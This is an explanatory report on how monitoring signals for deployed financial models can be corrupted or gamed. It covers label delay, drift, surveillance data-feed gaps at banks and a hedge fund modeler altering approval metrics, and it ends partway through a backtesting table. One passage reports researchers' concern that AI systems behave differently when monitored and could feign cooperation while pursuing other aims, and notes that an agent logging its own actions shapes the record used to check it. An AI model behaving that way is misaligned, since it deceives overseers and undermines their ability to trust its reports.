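# Reliability of the Monitoring Signals Used to Oversee Financial AI Systems in Operation

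## What is monitored in a financial model and who can distort it

Banks, funds and payment firms use statistical models and other AI systems to grant loans, stop fraudulent payments, identify suspicious customers and trade securities. A firm tests such a model on past data before deploying it, but customers, products, criminals and markets change afterwards, so the firm has to keep monitoring the model. It counts the alerts the model raises, compares this month's applicants with last year's, and checks old predictions against what happened later. A monitoring signal is any metric, alert or feedback that people use to judge whether a deployed model still works as intended.

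A monitoring signal is a measurement, so it can be wrong. A signal is corrupted if an accident or anyone's action has made it wrong, whatever the motive. It is gamed if someone deliberately makes it look better than the thing it measures. A corrupted signal often looks like an improvement. When reported fraud falls by a third, the model may have improved, the fraudsters may have moved to another bank, or the dispute form on the bank's website may have stopped working.

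### The systems and their decisions

A credit-scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and a lender uses the estimate to grant or refuse a loan, such as one for £5,000. A fraud model scores a card payment while the customer waits, and the bank approves, declines or holds it. Money-laundering detection uses weeks of account activity to help decide whether an investigator should look at a customer, such as one who has deposited cash at six branches in ten days. A trading model might set how many shares to sell in the next minute. Market-abuse surveillance checks traders' activity to help decide whether a compliance officer should review it, such as when someone places and cancels a string of large orders within seconds, which can be a way of faking demand to move the price.

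Language models produce text, which is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer. One British firm, for example, used AI to refine its replies to customer complaints, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. AI agents also take actions. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

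Agents with that much freedom are still rare in UK finance. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures describe only the firms that replied.

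### One card payment, from score to monthly report

Suppose that on 3 March a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a £420 phone online. The bank's fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.87, where 1 means near-certain fraud. Any payment that scores above the bank's alert threshold of 0.80 goes to an analyst for review. The analyst sees that the delivery address matches an old one on file and lets the payment through. The cardholder finds it on a statement six weeks later.

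| Step | When | Signal it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 March, in under a second | Spread of scores and inputs; share of missing fields |
| Alert | 3 March, at once | Number of alerts; alerts per thousand payments |
| Review | 3 March, or days later if the queue is long | Analyst's verdict; time to review; share of alerts confirmed as fraud |
| March report | 5 April | Summary of all the above for March |
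| Customer dispute | 14 April | Record that the payment was fraudulent |
| April report | 5 May | Disputes received in April, this one included |

The March report counts this alert as a false alarm, though the model was right and the analyst was wrong. The outcome label, the later record of what was true of a case, corrects this error. Here the label delay, the time between the model's decision and the label's arrival, is 42 days. It could easily have been longer, since card-scheme rules commonly allow about four months for a fraud dispute, and payment law in the EU and the UK gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment.

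Even when the label arrives, it may be counted in the wrong month. If the bank counts fraud by the date of the dispute, the April report shows a loss from a decision made in March. And unless someone corrects the analyst's verdict, the bank holds two contradictory labels for one payment. A team that retrains the model on analysts' verdicts will then train it to treat payments like this one as legitimate.

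The time it takes to check a model's output against the actual outcome varies widely between financial systems. A trading model's forecast for the next minute can be checked a minute later. Lenders often define default as 90 days of missed payments at any point in the first year, so they can't have a full set of labels for January's loans until at least the following January. For money laundering, the label may never come, because the bank reports a suspicion to the authorities and often hears nothing back.

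### Precision, recall and drift

A fraud model might screen a million card payments in a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 2,000 payments, and 600 of those are fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flagged, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a model that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9% of payments, compared with 99.82% for this one.

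Precision can be calculated as soon as analysts finish their reviews, and it is only as accurate as their verdicts. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on how much fraud is among the 998,000 payments that nobody reviewed. In this example the model caught 600 frauds and missed 400, so its true recall is 60%. If customers notice and dispute only half of the missed frauds, the bank's records show 800 frauds in total, and recall appears to be 75%. One way to look for the missed frauds is below-threshold testing, in which the firm investigates a sample of cases that raised no alert.

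Many models give a probability and not just a flag. These probabilities also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about one in twenty loans with a predicted default risk of 5% should default. A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. If a trading desk's risk model forecasts a daily loss that the desk should exceed on only one day in a hundred, the desk should exceed it on two or three days out of 250. Ten such days would be a bad sign, and none in several years would also be unusual.

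Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. Write x for a model's inputs and y for the outcome. The data a model meets then follow

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and either factor can move. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. A lender that starts advertising to students will see younger applicants with thinner credit histories. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes. If rents jump, applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year will default more often, and nothing on the application form need look different.

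The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the mix of a model's inputs or scores has changed between two times by comparing the share of cases in each feature or score band. It does not use outcomes, so it can be near zero even when the model's predictions have become badly wrong.

### Four sources of distortion

Accident is probably the easiest cause of distortion to explain. For example, a software update renames a field, so the merchant's country starts arriving blank and the data pipeline fills in a default value. Scores then drop, which reduces the number of alerts, and the dashboard shows no sign of a problem.

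Outsiders adapt to the model to get past it. Card thieves try small payments to find out what goes through, and launderers split cash deposits to stay under a limit they know or guess. Few of them care about the bank's monthly report, but their evasion makes the report look better because crimes the model no longer detects are also missing from the alert counts.

Insiders can distort a signal when their pay or standing depends on it. An analyst with a target for cases closed per day has a reason to close doubtful ones, and a manager with a target for fraud losses has a reason to book a loss as something else. Much of this distortion comes from haste and convenient judgement calls rather than outright lies. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US bank regulators give misaligned incentives between model developers and validators as an example of a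 conflict of interest. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), record that a participant in one of their workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

The monitored system can also distort the evidence about itself, and in the simplest cases this requires no intelligence. When a fraud model leads the bank to decline a payment, no dispute will follow, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was genuine. Applicants whom a credit model screens out leave no repayment record with that lender. An AI agent that logs its own actions writes the record that people use to check it. Rao and colleagues add that some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored, and they cite researchers who fear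 that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue other aims when detection looks unlikely. That evidence comes from general AI research, not from banks.

An attack on a model is different from a distortion of the signal that should reveal the attack. A thief who shapes payments so that they score low has attacked the model, but if the victims complain, disputes rise and the signal still works. If the thief instead invents a person, opens a credit card in that name, runs up a balance and vanishes, there is no victim to dispute the charges. The bank may write the balance off as an ordinary bad debt, in which case the fraud figures stay flat even though the fraud model has failed. Conversely, if staff start recording disputes as customer error, the fraud rate falls even though the model has not improved.

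A bank needs a better model if thieves are evading the current one more often, but if its labels are corrupted, it needs to repair them before retraining so that the new model doesn't learn the same errors.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it for control comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, put it forward in a 1975 paper. Economists had found a fairly steady relation in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the authorities could control the growth of money by setting interest rates. The authorities tried to rely on this relation in the early 1970s, just after reforms that freed banks to compete for deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than the equations had predicted. Goodhart concluded more generally that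 a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted by Rao and colleagues.

The events that followed more closely resemble what can happen inside a bank's monitoring. At times between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme known as the corset. Banks responded by helping companies borrow from investors through bills that stayed off the banks' balance sheets. Measured money growth slowed, but much of the borrowing continued elsewhere.

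The money equations and the corset failed in different ways. The equations broke down without anyone needing to cheat, because behaviour changed when the banking rules and the policy changed. Under the corset, banks deliberately worked around the measured figure. A fraud department that starts ranking its analysts by alerts closed per day is exposed to both kinds of failure. Closures per day will go up, and managers will learn less from the figure about how well anyone reviews an alert.

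Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge in choosing what to monitor. They paired it with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Alert counts are a likely example of that habit, since the software produces them automatically. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less reliable once it is a target, but not by how much or how fast. To determine whether a particular signal has become unreliable, someone has to compare it with evidence that the target doesn't affect.

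### What US supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on model risk that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as letter SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Two of the principles they kept directly concern monitoring signals. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes, for instance through backtests. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected despite possible changes in products, exposures, clients, market conditions or the relevance of the data. The bank sets its own performance thresholds. How often it reports depends on the kind of model, how important it is and whether new data are available. If performance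 deviates too far, the bank may adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one.

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. A footnote in the guidance still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Examiners could therefore still act against a bank with broken monitoring, but they would need grounds other than the guidance.

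The guidance is also narrower in scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). "Model" now means a complex quantitative method and excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That could exclude much of money-laundering detection, where a control can be as simple as flagging every account with more than a fixed sum of cash deposits in a week. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on money-laundering models without replacing it.

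The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Banks must use their general risk management to find suitable controls for them. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, and in November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its AI examinations.

Orrick's list of what was dropped from the 2011 text includes detailed discussion of early-warning metrics, backtests for trading risk, and override analysis. An override occurs when staff set aside a model's output. A rising number of overrides can show that experienced people have stopped trusting a model months before the outcome labels arrive. The new text also puts less weight on separate reporting lines for validators, and the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on the organisation chart. They still ask for "effective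 challenge" by experts with enough independence to stay objective. The lighter approach has some justification, since banks had complained that supervisors applied the old guidance as if it were a rulebook, especially to small banks. But independence is the main protection against insiders distorting the signals, and banks now have more room to reduce it.

### UK and EU duties

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024. They cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and risk mitigants. The PRA applies them to every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built it or bought it. A bank's language model can therefore fall within the British principles while the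 American guidance leaves it out. However, *SS1/23* is aimed only at firms with permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models, so many smaller lenders and payment firms are outside it. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), those firms with permission should also assess their stress-test models against the principles from 16 April 2026.

The FCA has a wider reach and has chosen not to write new rules for AI. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to the National Law Review's summary, the good firms monitored customer outcomes so that they could deal with problems quickly, and had clear routes for escalating them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some others failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Legal 500 reports that the survey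 found controls on data before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards, and that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contract terms for highly material systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, the firm may be reading signals that the vendor chose.

EU law imposes binding monitoring duties that depend on what the model does. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own credit models to set its capital must regularly compare predicted and actual default rates for each rating grade and analyse gaps outside the expected range. The EU's technical standards on algorithmic trading require firms to monitor their trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

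The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, which it classes as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Providers must collect and analyse performance data after sale, and firms that use the systems must monitor their operation, though a bank can meet the latter duty by following the internal-governance rules it already has under financial law. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

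### How mature the methods are

Supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic assume that firms know how to monitor a model. The NIST report is a useful check on that assumption. A team from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers on monitoring AI after deployment and drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models that were given the abstracts. In April and May 2025 the team held three workshops, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for a consortium that NIST runs. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, but the three counts in its appendix add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers.

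They settled on six things to monitor: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for this monitoring are at an early stage. Participants didn't know which tools anyone had vetted or what to do once an anomaly appeared. The obstacles to checking whether a system still works were the same as for the card payment above. Drift is hard to detect, and outcome labels come late, cost a lot or never arrive.

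Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners and researchers say. They did not test any monitoring method themselves or study finance in particular. One participant held finance up as an example because it already has refined threat models for finding indicators of harm, while other sectors are still working towards them. That seems fair for credit scoring, since the OCC had guidance for examining such models as early as 1997. The NIST paper focused mainly on generative AI, so its verdict applies most strongly to language models and agents, which the US guidance leaves to each bank's judgement.

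## Checking that the monitor receives all the data

Precision, recall, drift measures and alert counts describe only the cases that reach the monitoring system. If a tenth of a bank's payments never arrive, all of these figures can still look normal. It makes sense to check completeness first, because adjusting an alert threshold has no effect on payments the system never receives.

How much a gap harms recall depends on which cases are missing:

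true recall = recall on the cases received × share of the bad cases received.

Suppose a model flags 60% of the bad cases it receives, and 6% of all cases never reach it. If cases go missing at random, the model receives about 94% of the bad ones, and its true recall is about 56%. If the missing cases include 40% of the bad ones, its true recall is 36%. Criminals who notice that activity on one route is not questioned will tend to use that route more, so the missing cases probably include more than 6% of the bad ones.

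### Three failures in market-abuse surveillance

UK firms must look for market abuse in their own and their clients' trading and report suspicions to the regulator, the FCA. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three unnamed firms whose automated surveillance had failed without their noticing.

Firm A bought a surveillance system from an outside supplier. The system's rule for detecting insider dealing could flag a trade only when there was both a significant price move and a news release. The news feed was inactive, but nobody noticed because the firm had skipped the necessary testing when it put the system into production. As a result, the rule could not raise any alerts for over three years. The firm discovered the problem only when the FCA asked about some suspicious trading that the firm had never reported.

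It should be easy to notice when a scenario produces no alerts for three years. If a firm expected only two alerts a month from that scenario, and they arrived independently, the chance of six months with none would be e⁻¹², or about six in a million. But someone has to count alerts for each scenario separately, because a total across all scenarios can easily hide the fact that one produced none.

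Firm B wrote its own model to find insider dealing in corporate bonds. The model was meant to raise an alert if a bond's price moved by at least a set percentage within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm traded that bond on Wednesday. The mistake made no difference for bonds that the firm traded every day, but for a bond that it traded on one day in twenty, the model could miss most of the price moves that should have raised an alert.

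The fault lasted for several years. During that time the model still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA, so the firm believed it worked. Then someone in the front office, where trading takes place, raised a concern with compliance. The compliance team looked for a matching alert and found none.

Firm C gave clients direct access to trading venues. Some clients connected to one venue without going through the firm's own systems, and a separate data feed recorded their orders. The firm thought it was sending all of that feed to its surveillance system every day, but for several years the system did not receive it. Orders that took the ordinary route still produced alerts, which may have reassured the firm that the other orders were being monitored too. The FCA has seen similar problems at other firms. It doesn't explain how Firm C discovered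 the gap.

The good alerts at Firms B and C were evidence only that the surveillance worked on the cases that produced them. The two firms would have needed different checks to find what was missed. Firm C could have compared the number of orders placed with the number that reached the monitor. At Firm B, the monitor may have received all the data, but its code then ignored some of it. To find that fault, someone would have had to list the large price moves independently, look for trades shortly before each one, and check whether the model had flagged those trades.

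The FCA gives no figures for how common such failures are. In its experience, some firms find and fix them within a few weeks, others take several months, and a few have been unaware of a fault for two years or more.

### JPMorgan's exchange feeds

JPMorgan had a gap much like Firm C's, but far larger. In June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered that its surveillance was missing data from other venues. The gaps affected at least 30 venues worldwide, and some went back to at least 2014. On one US futures exchange, the bank failed to monitor more than 99% of order messages, billions in all, between 2014 and 2021. These facts, which JPMorgan admitted, come from *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. The bank said the missing messages on that exchange came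 largely from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets clients send orders to an exchange under a bank's membership.

The bank had not configured some data feeds to deliver complete data to its surveillance tools. In a quarterly reconciliation, it compared the data sent with the data received, but it left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges. It assumed that these came from a "golden source" and needed no testing. The exchanges' records may well have been perfect, but the data went missing on the way into the bank's surveillance tools.

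The gap also undermined an assurance that JPMorgan gave the CFTC as part of its September 2020 settlement of spoofing charges. Spoofing is faking demand with orders that the trader means to cancel. The bank said that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. It has since told the regulator that it didn't know about the gaps at the time. Even a correct count of exchanges would have been little use, because it doesn't show how many of each exchange's orders reach the monitor.

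In 2024 the OCC (2024) fined the bank $250 million and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) added a $200 million fine but credited up to $100 million of the other payments against it, so the bank owed about $448 million in all. The OCC ended its separate order for corrective action on 30 March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

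### Metro Bank's rejected records

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank, a British bank it fined £16.7 million, describes in unusual detail how a data feed failed and what would have revealed the failure. Metro's money-laundering monitor accepted a transaction only if it already held a record of the account, and accepted an account only if it held a record of the customer. Each day a program extracted new records from one of the bank's databases and sent them to the monitor.

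A fault in the program's date logic made it leave out the record of any account that a customer opened and used on the same day. The monitor then rejected every transaction on that account until the record was updated. From June 2016 to July 2019, this affected about 166,000 accounts and over 46.5 million transactions, worth more than £31.5 billion. Other faults in the data brought the total to over 60 million unmonitored transactions by December 2020, about 6% of the bank's transactions by number and 7.6% by value.

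The monitor put rejected records into folders that staff labelled "Bad Data", and nobody regularly reviewed them. The folders also held internal transactions that didn't need monitoring, so it was hard to tell how many customer transactions they contained. Junior staff tried to raise the problem in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a steering group agreed to review it, but the decision was missing from the final minutes and the group didn't discuss the matter again until April 2019. By then the bank had found the date fault while testing an upgrade to its core banking system.

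In December 2020 Metro introduced a daily check that the monitor had received every record. Its database sent the monitor the number of customer, account and transaction records in each delivery, and the bank compared this with the total number the monitor had accepted or rejected. If the totals differed, the financial-crime team got an email. The FCA considers this an effective reconciliation that the bank should have had from the start.

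The daily count is a good control, but its totals could have matched throughout the date fault. The database had sent the missing transactions and the monitor had rejected them, so both totals would have included them. A bank also needs an alarm for unusually high rejections, and it should take some counts from its main ledger so that they include any transactions the extraction program omits.

Repairing the gap was slow. The monitor couldn't load old transactions, so Metro had to run the monitor's scenarios on them separately. A coding error in that exercise left out some customers, and the bank found another 4,946 alerts after an audit. The full review led to 153 new reports of suspicious activity. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports about the customers covered by the review, which means many of the suspicious customers had come to its attention in other ways.

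### Transactions that TD Bank chose not to monitor

TD Bank's American business chose to leave whole classes of transaction out of its monitoring, whereas JPMorgan and Metro had meant to monitor the data they lost. After about 2011, TD's automated money-laundering monitoring excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques and all transfers between accounts at the bank. The Department of Justice described these exclusions as intentional. According to one of its charging documents, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value from January 2018 to April 2024. That amounted to over 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

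Bank staff knew about the gap. In 2012 they proposed scenarios for clearing-house payments, but an executive rejected them. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020, without success. The bank had also switched off several scenarios for large cash activity by businesses in 2011. It planned to recalibrate and restart them, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering them.

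A transaction can also reach a scenario that has almost no chance of flagging it. In 2020 TD added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged deposits of more than $10,000 or transfers of more than $9,000 over five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 over 30 days. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was true, but the monitoring was close to useless. A quick comparison of the scenarios' thresholds with the bank's Zelle limits would have shown this.

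Leaving transactions out can be reasonable. Metro's internal transactions needed no monitoring, and the Justice Department acknowledges that TD's unmonitored transactions included lower-risk ones. But an ordinary reconciliation can't detect an intentional exclusion. If a bank decides not to send cheques to the monitor, the counts still agree because no cheques were expected. A bank therefore needs a list of every product and payment type, with the monitoring that applies to each. Each exclusion should have a reason, an owner and a review date. TD had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008.

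### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Regulators are still finding gaps of both kinds. In November 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland fined Coinbase Europe, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, about €21.5 million. According to the bank's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025), the firm failed to monitor 30,442,437 transactions properly over 12 months because of faulty configuration. These transactions were worth over €176 billion and made up about 31% of the firm's transactions in that period. Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) reported that Coinbase called its coding errors inadvertent.

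Coinbase took almost three years to finish monitoring those transactions and then reported 2,708 suspicions, about one for every 11,000 affected transactions. Metro's rate was about one for every 300,000. The comparison is rough because the two firms had different customers and Metro had already filed many reports. Still, the number of missing transactions is a poor guide to how much suspicious activity a gap has hidden.

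In 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that the broker failed to fix deficiencies that a 2018 order had identified, and as a result left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored.

FinCEN and the OCC fined Bank of America $1.2 billion in October 2026 for failings that included not properly monitoring trillions of dollars in transactions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). Much of the case concerned thresholds and too few investigators, but Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) also describes a coverage gap, in which high-risk customers' deposits of tens of billions of dollars in money orders and similar instruments went effectively unmonitored.

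The same article suggests that a high share of cases starting with an enquiry from the police or another bank is a warning sign. If outsiders keep finding suspicious customers before the bank does, its monitoring may not be receiving those customers' transactions. The bank can make this check without access to the missing data. The check would have given Firm A reason to suspect a gap, but only after outsiders had noticed something.

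### Counting orders by venue

Suppose the trading venues' month-end statements show that a broker's clients placed 1,000,000 orders that month, but the broker's surveillance database contains only 940,000 of them.

| Venue | Orders placed | Orders received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420,000 | 420,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 310,000 | 310,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 60,000 | 0 | 0% |
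| All | 1,000,000 | 940,000 | 94% |

The surveillance system receives no orders from Venue 4, but a manager who sees only the bottom row might guess that the system drops a few orders from every venue. If the system raises one alert per thousand orders it receives, it produces 940 alerts, and the alert rate looks the same as it would with complete data. The PSI won't reveal the gap either if Venue 4 has been missing since the system started, because its orders are absent from both of the months being compared.

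Any alarm that looks for a sudden fall in volume has the same problem. At Firms A, B and C and at Metro, the fault was there from the start, and JPMorgan's oldest gaps go back to about the time it adopted its surveillance system, so none of these firms had a normal month to compare with. Regulators' cases probably overstate how often faults are there from the start, since a feed that stops abruptly is easier to notice and fix before a regulator gets involved. Still, because such faults occur, a firm needs a count from outside the monitoring system as well as the system's own history.

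The list of venues must also come from outside the surveillance data. If the broker builds the table from that data, Venue 4 won't have a row. Exchange memberships and invoices for trading fees are better starting points. The OCC's order *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* required the bank to have an accurate and complete inventory of venues and automated reconciliation of their order and trade data.

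Totals can also agree by accident. If the system loads 60,000 of Venue 1's orders twice, it will hold 1,000,000 records and the bottom row will show 100%. The broker can avoid this by matching order numbers to find both missing and duplicate orders.

A firm should repeat the comparison by product and by how the client connects, since Firm C's gap affected only clients with a direct connection. It should also set a tolerance for each group, because an overall tolerance of 1% would miss the loss of every order from a venue with 10,000 orders. For payments, a bank should compare value as well as number. TD monitored 8% of its transactions by number but 26% by value, because the monitored transactions were on average about four times as large as the unmonitored ones.

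### Testing feeds and system changes

A connected feed can still deliver nothing useful. The simplest test records when the last item arrived and how many came that day, and raises an alarm if a busy feed goes quiet. That might have caught Firm A's missing news, if someone had included the news feed in the test. But it wouldn't catch outdated content, such as the shortlist of high-risk countries that TD's scenarios relied on, which the bank did not update after 2013. For reference data like this, the test should compare the monitor's copy with the current official version.

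Tracing a few known cases from the source to the monitor also helps. For a news feed, a tester can pick yesterday's largest takeover announcement and check that the insider-dealing scenario received it. For orders, the tester can take ten order numbers from each venue's records and look for them in the surveillance system. Ten orders are enough to detect that a venue's data is missing entirely, but too few to reliably detect the loss of one order in a thousand. Calibrating thresholds finds neither problem, yet about half of the nine banks whose testing the FCA reviewed in 2023 focused mainly on calibration.

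A firm should repeat these checks after every system change, including changes to systems that seem unrelated to monitoring. A new field in a payments database or a new type of account can make the monitor start rejecting records. The firm can test for this by saving one day's data, processing it before and after the change, and comparing the numbers received, rejected and flagged for each venue and product. It should explain any difference before the change goes live. It should then reconcile the first few days of live data as well, because the saved data won't include products launched since it was saved.

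## Measures that can be altered by the people they judge

A monitoring system can receive every record and still give a false reading if the people under review can change the model, its settings or the formula behind the measure. They often have good reasons for that access. Researchers need to tune the models they build, and traders may be the first to notice that a risk formula misprices their positions. A firm can't just remove their access, so it needs a way to tell useful changes from those that only improve the reported number.

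### Two Sigma's correlation check

Two Sigma is a New York hedge fund manager that trades on forecasts from many models at once. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, published an order finding that one of the firm's modelers had changed models already being used to trade clients' money. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

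A new model at Two Sigma had to add something to the models already in use, so approval depended partly on a low correlation between its forecasts and theirs. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose two models each earn one unit of return per unit of risk, and the firm puts equal money behind both. Together they earn

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

units of return per unit of risk, where ρ is the correlation between their returns. If ρ is 0, the result is 1.41, so the second model is well worth having. If ρ is 0.9, the result is 1.03 and the second model adds almost nothing. A firm that believes ρ is 0 when it is really 0.9 also takes about 38% more risk than it intended, because it has placed nearly the same bet twice.

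The parameters that controlled this correlation were stored in a database that many employees could change. Staff had recognised the danger by March 2019. Two Sigma's ticket process for changes didn't require anyone to review them. Between November 2021 and August 2023, the modeler changed the parameters of 14 live models after the firm had approved them. The firm kept treating these models as different from the others, although the measure that had justified their approval no longer described them.

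Some Two Sigma funds and client accounts earned over $400 million more than they would have without the changes, while others earned about $165 million less. The net effect was a gain, so monitoring the models' total profit would have given no reason for concern. Two Sigma found the changes in August 2023, when it began monitoring the database. It repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

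### The case against Jian Wu

In September 2025 US authorities brought a civil case and criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm his models made unique forecasts when his changes had made them replicate other models' forecasts.

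The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025) that, before the models were approved, Wu secretly tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, locking the live settings would have solved only part of the problem, because the evidence used to approve the models was already misleading. Prosecutors also allege that after the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

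Stempel (2025), in *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*, reports that employees noticed in 2023 that Wu's models were more correlated with other models than expected. Continuing to recalculate the approval measure on live forecasts could therefore have exposed the problem much earlier.

Wu denies responsibility for the losses. According to ThinkAdvisor, he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions in a December 2023 court filing, and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The SEC's findings about Two Sigma support the complaint about weak controls, though weak controls and individual misconduct can occur together. If unapproved changes were common, the firm also had reason to doubt the recorded correlations of models that nobody has accused Wu of changing.

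Wu said his pay for 2021 was $2.8 million, and prosecutors say he received about $23 million for 2022. Stempel reports that Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when the SEC sued.

Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. News coverage since then does not appear to mention an arrest, plea or trial, and no court has tested the allegations.

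### How a bank backtests value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, here 1%. A common way to calculate it is to apply the market movements of each of the past 500 days to the bank's current positions and sort the 500 results. The fifth-worst result is roughly the 1% loss. Whoever runs this calculation chooses how far back the data go, which prices stand in for assets that seldom trade, and how to value complex contracts. A bank can lower its VaR without selling any positions if it chooses a period that leaves out the last crisis.

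The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, published a test for such models in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The test counts exceptions, the days on which the loss was bigger than VaR, over 250 trading days. If each day is independent and has probability p of an exception, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

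P(k) = C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. An accurate model has p = 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the other values.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
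| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
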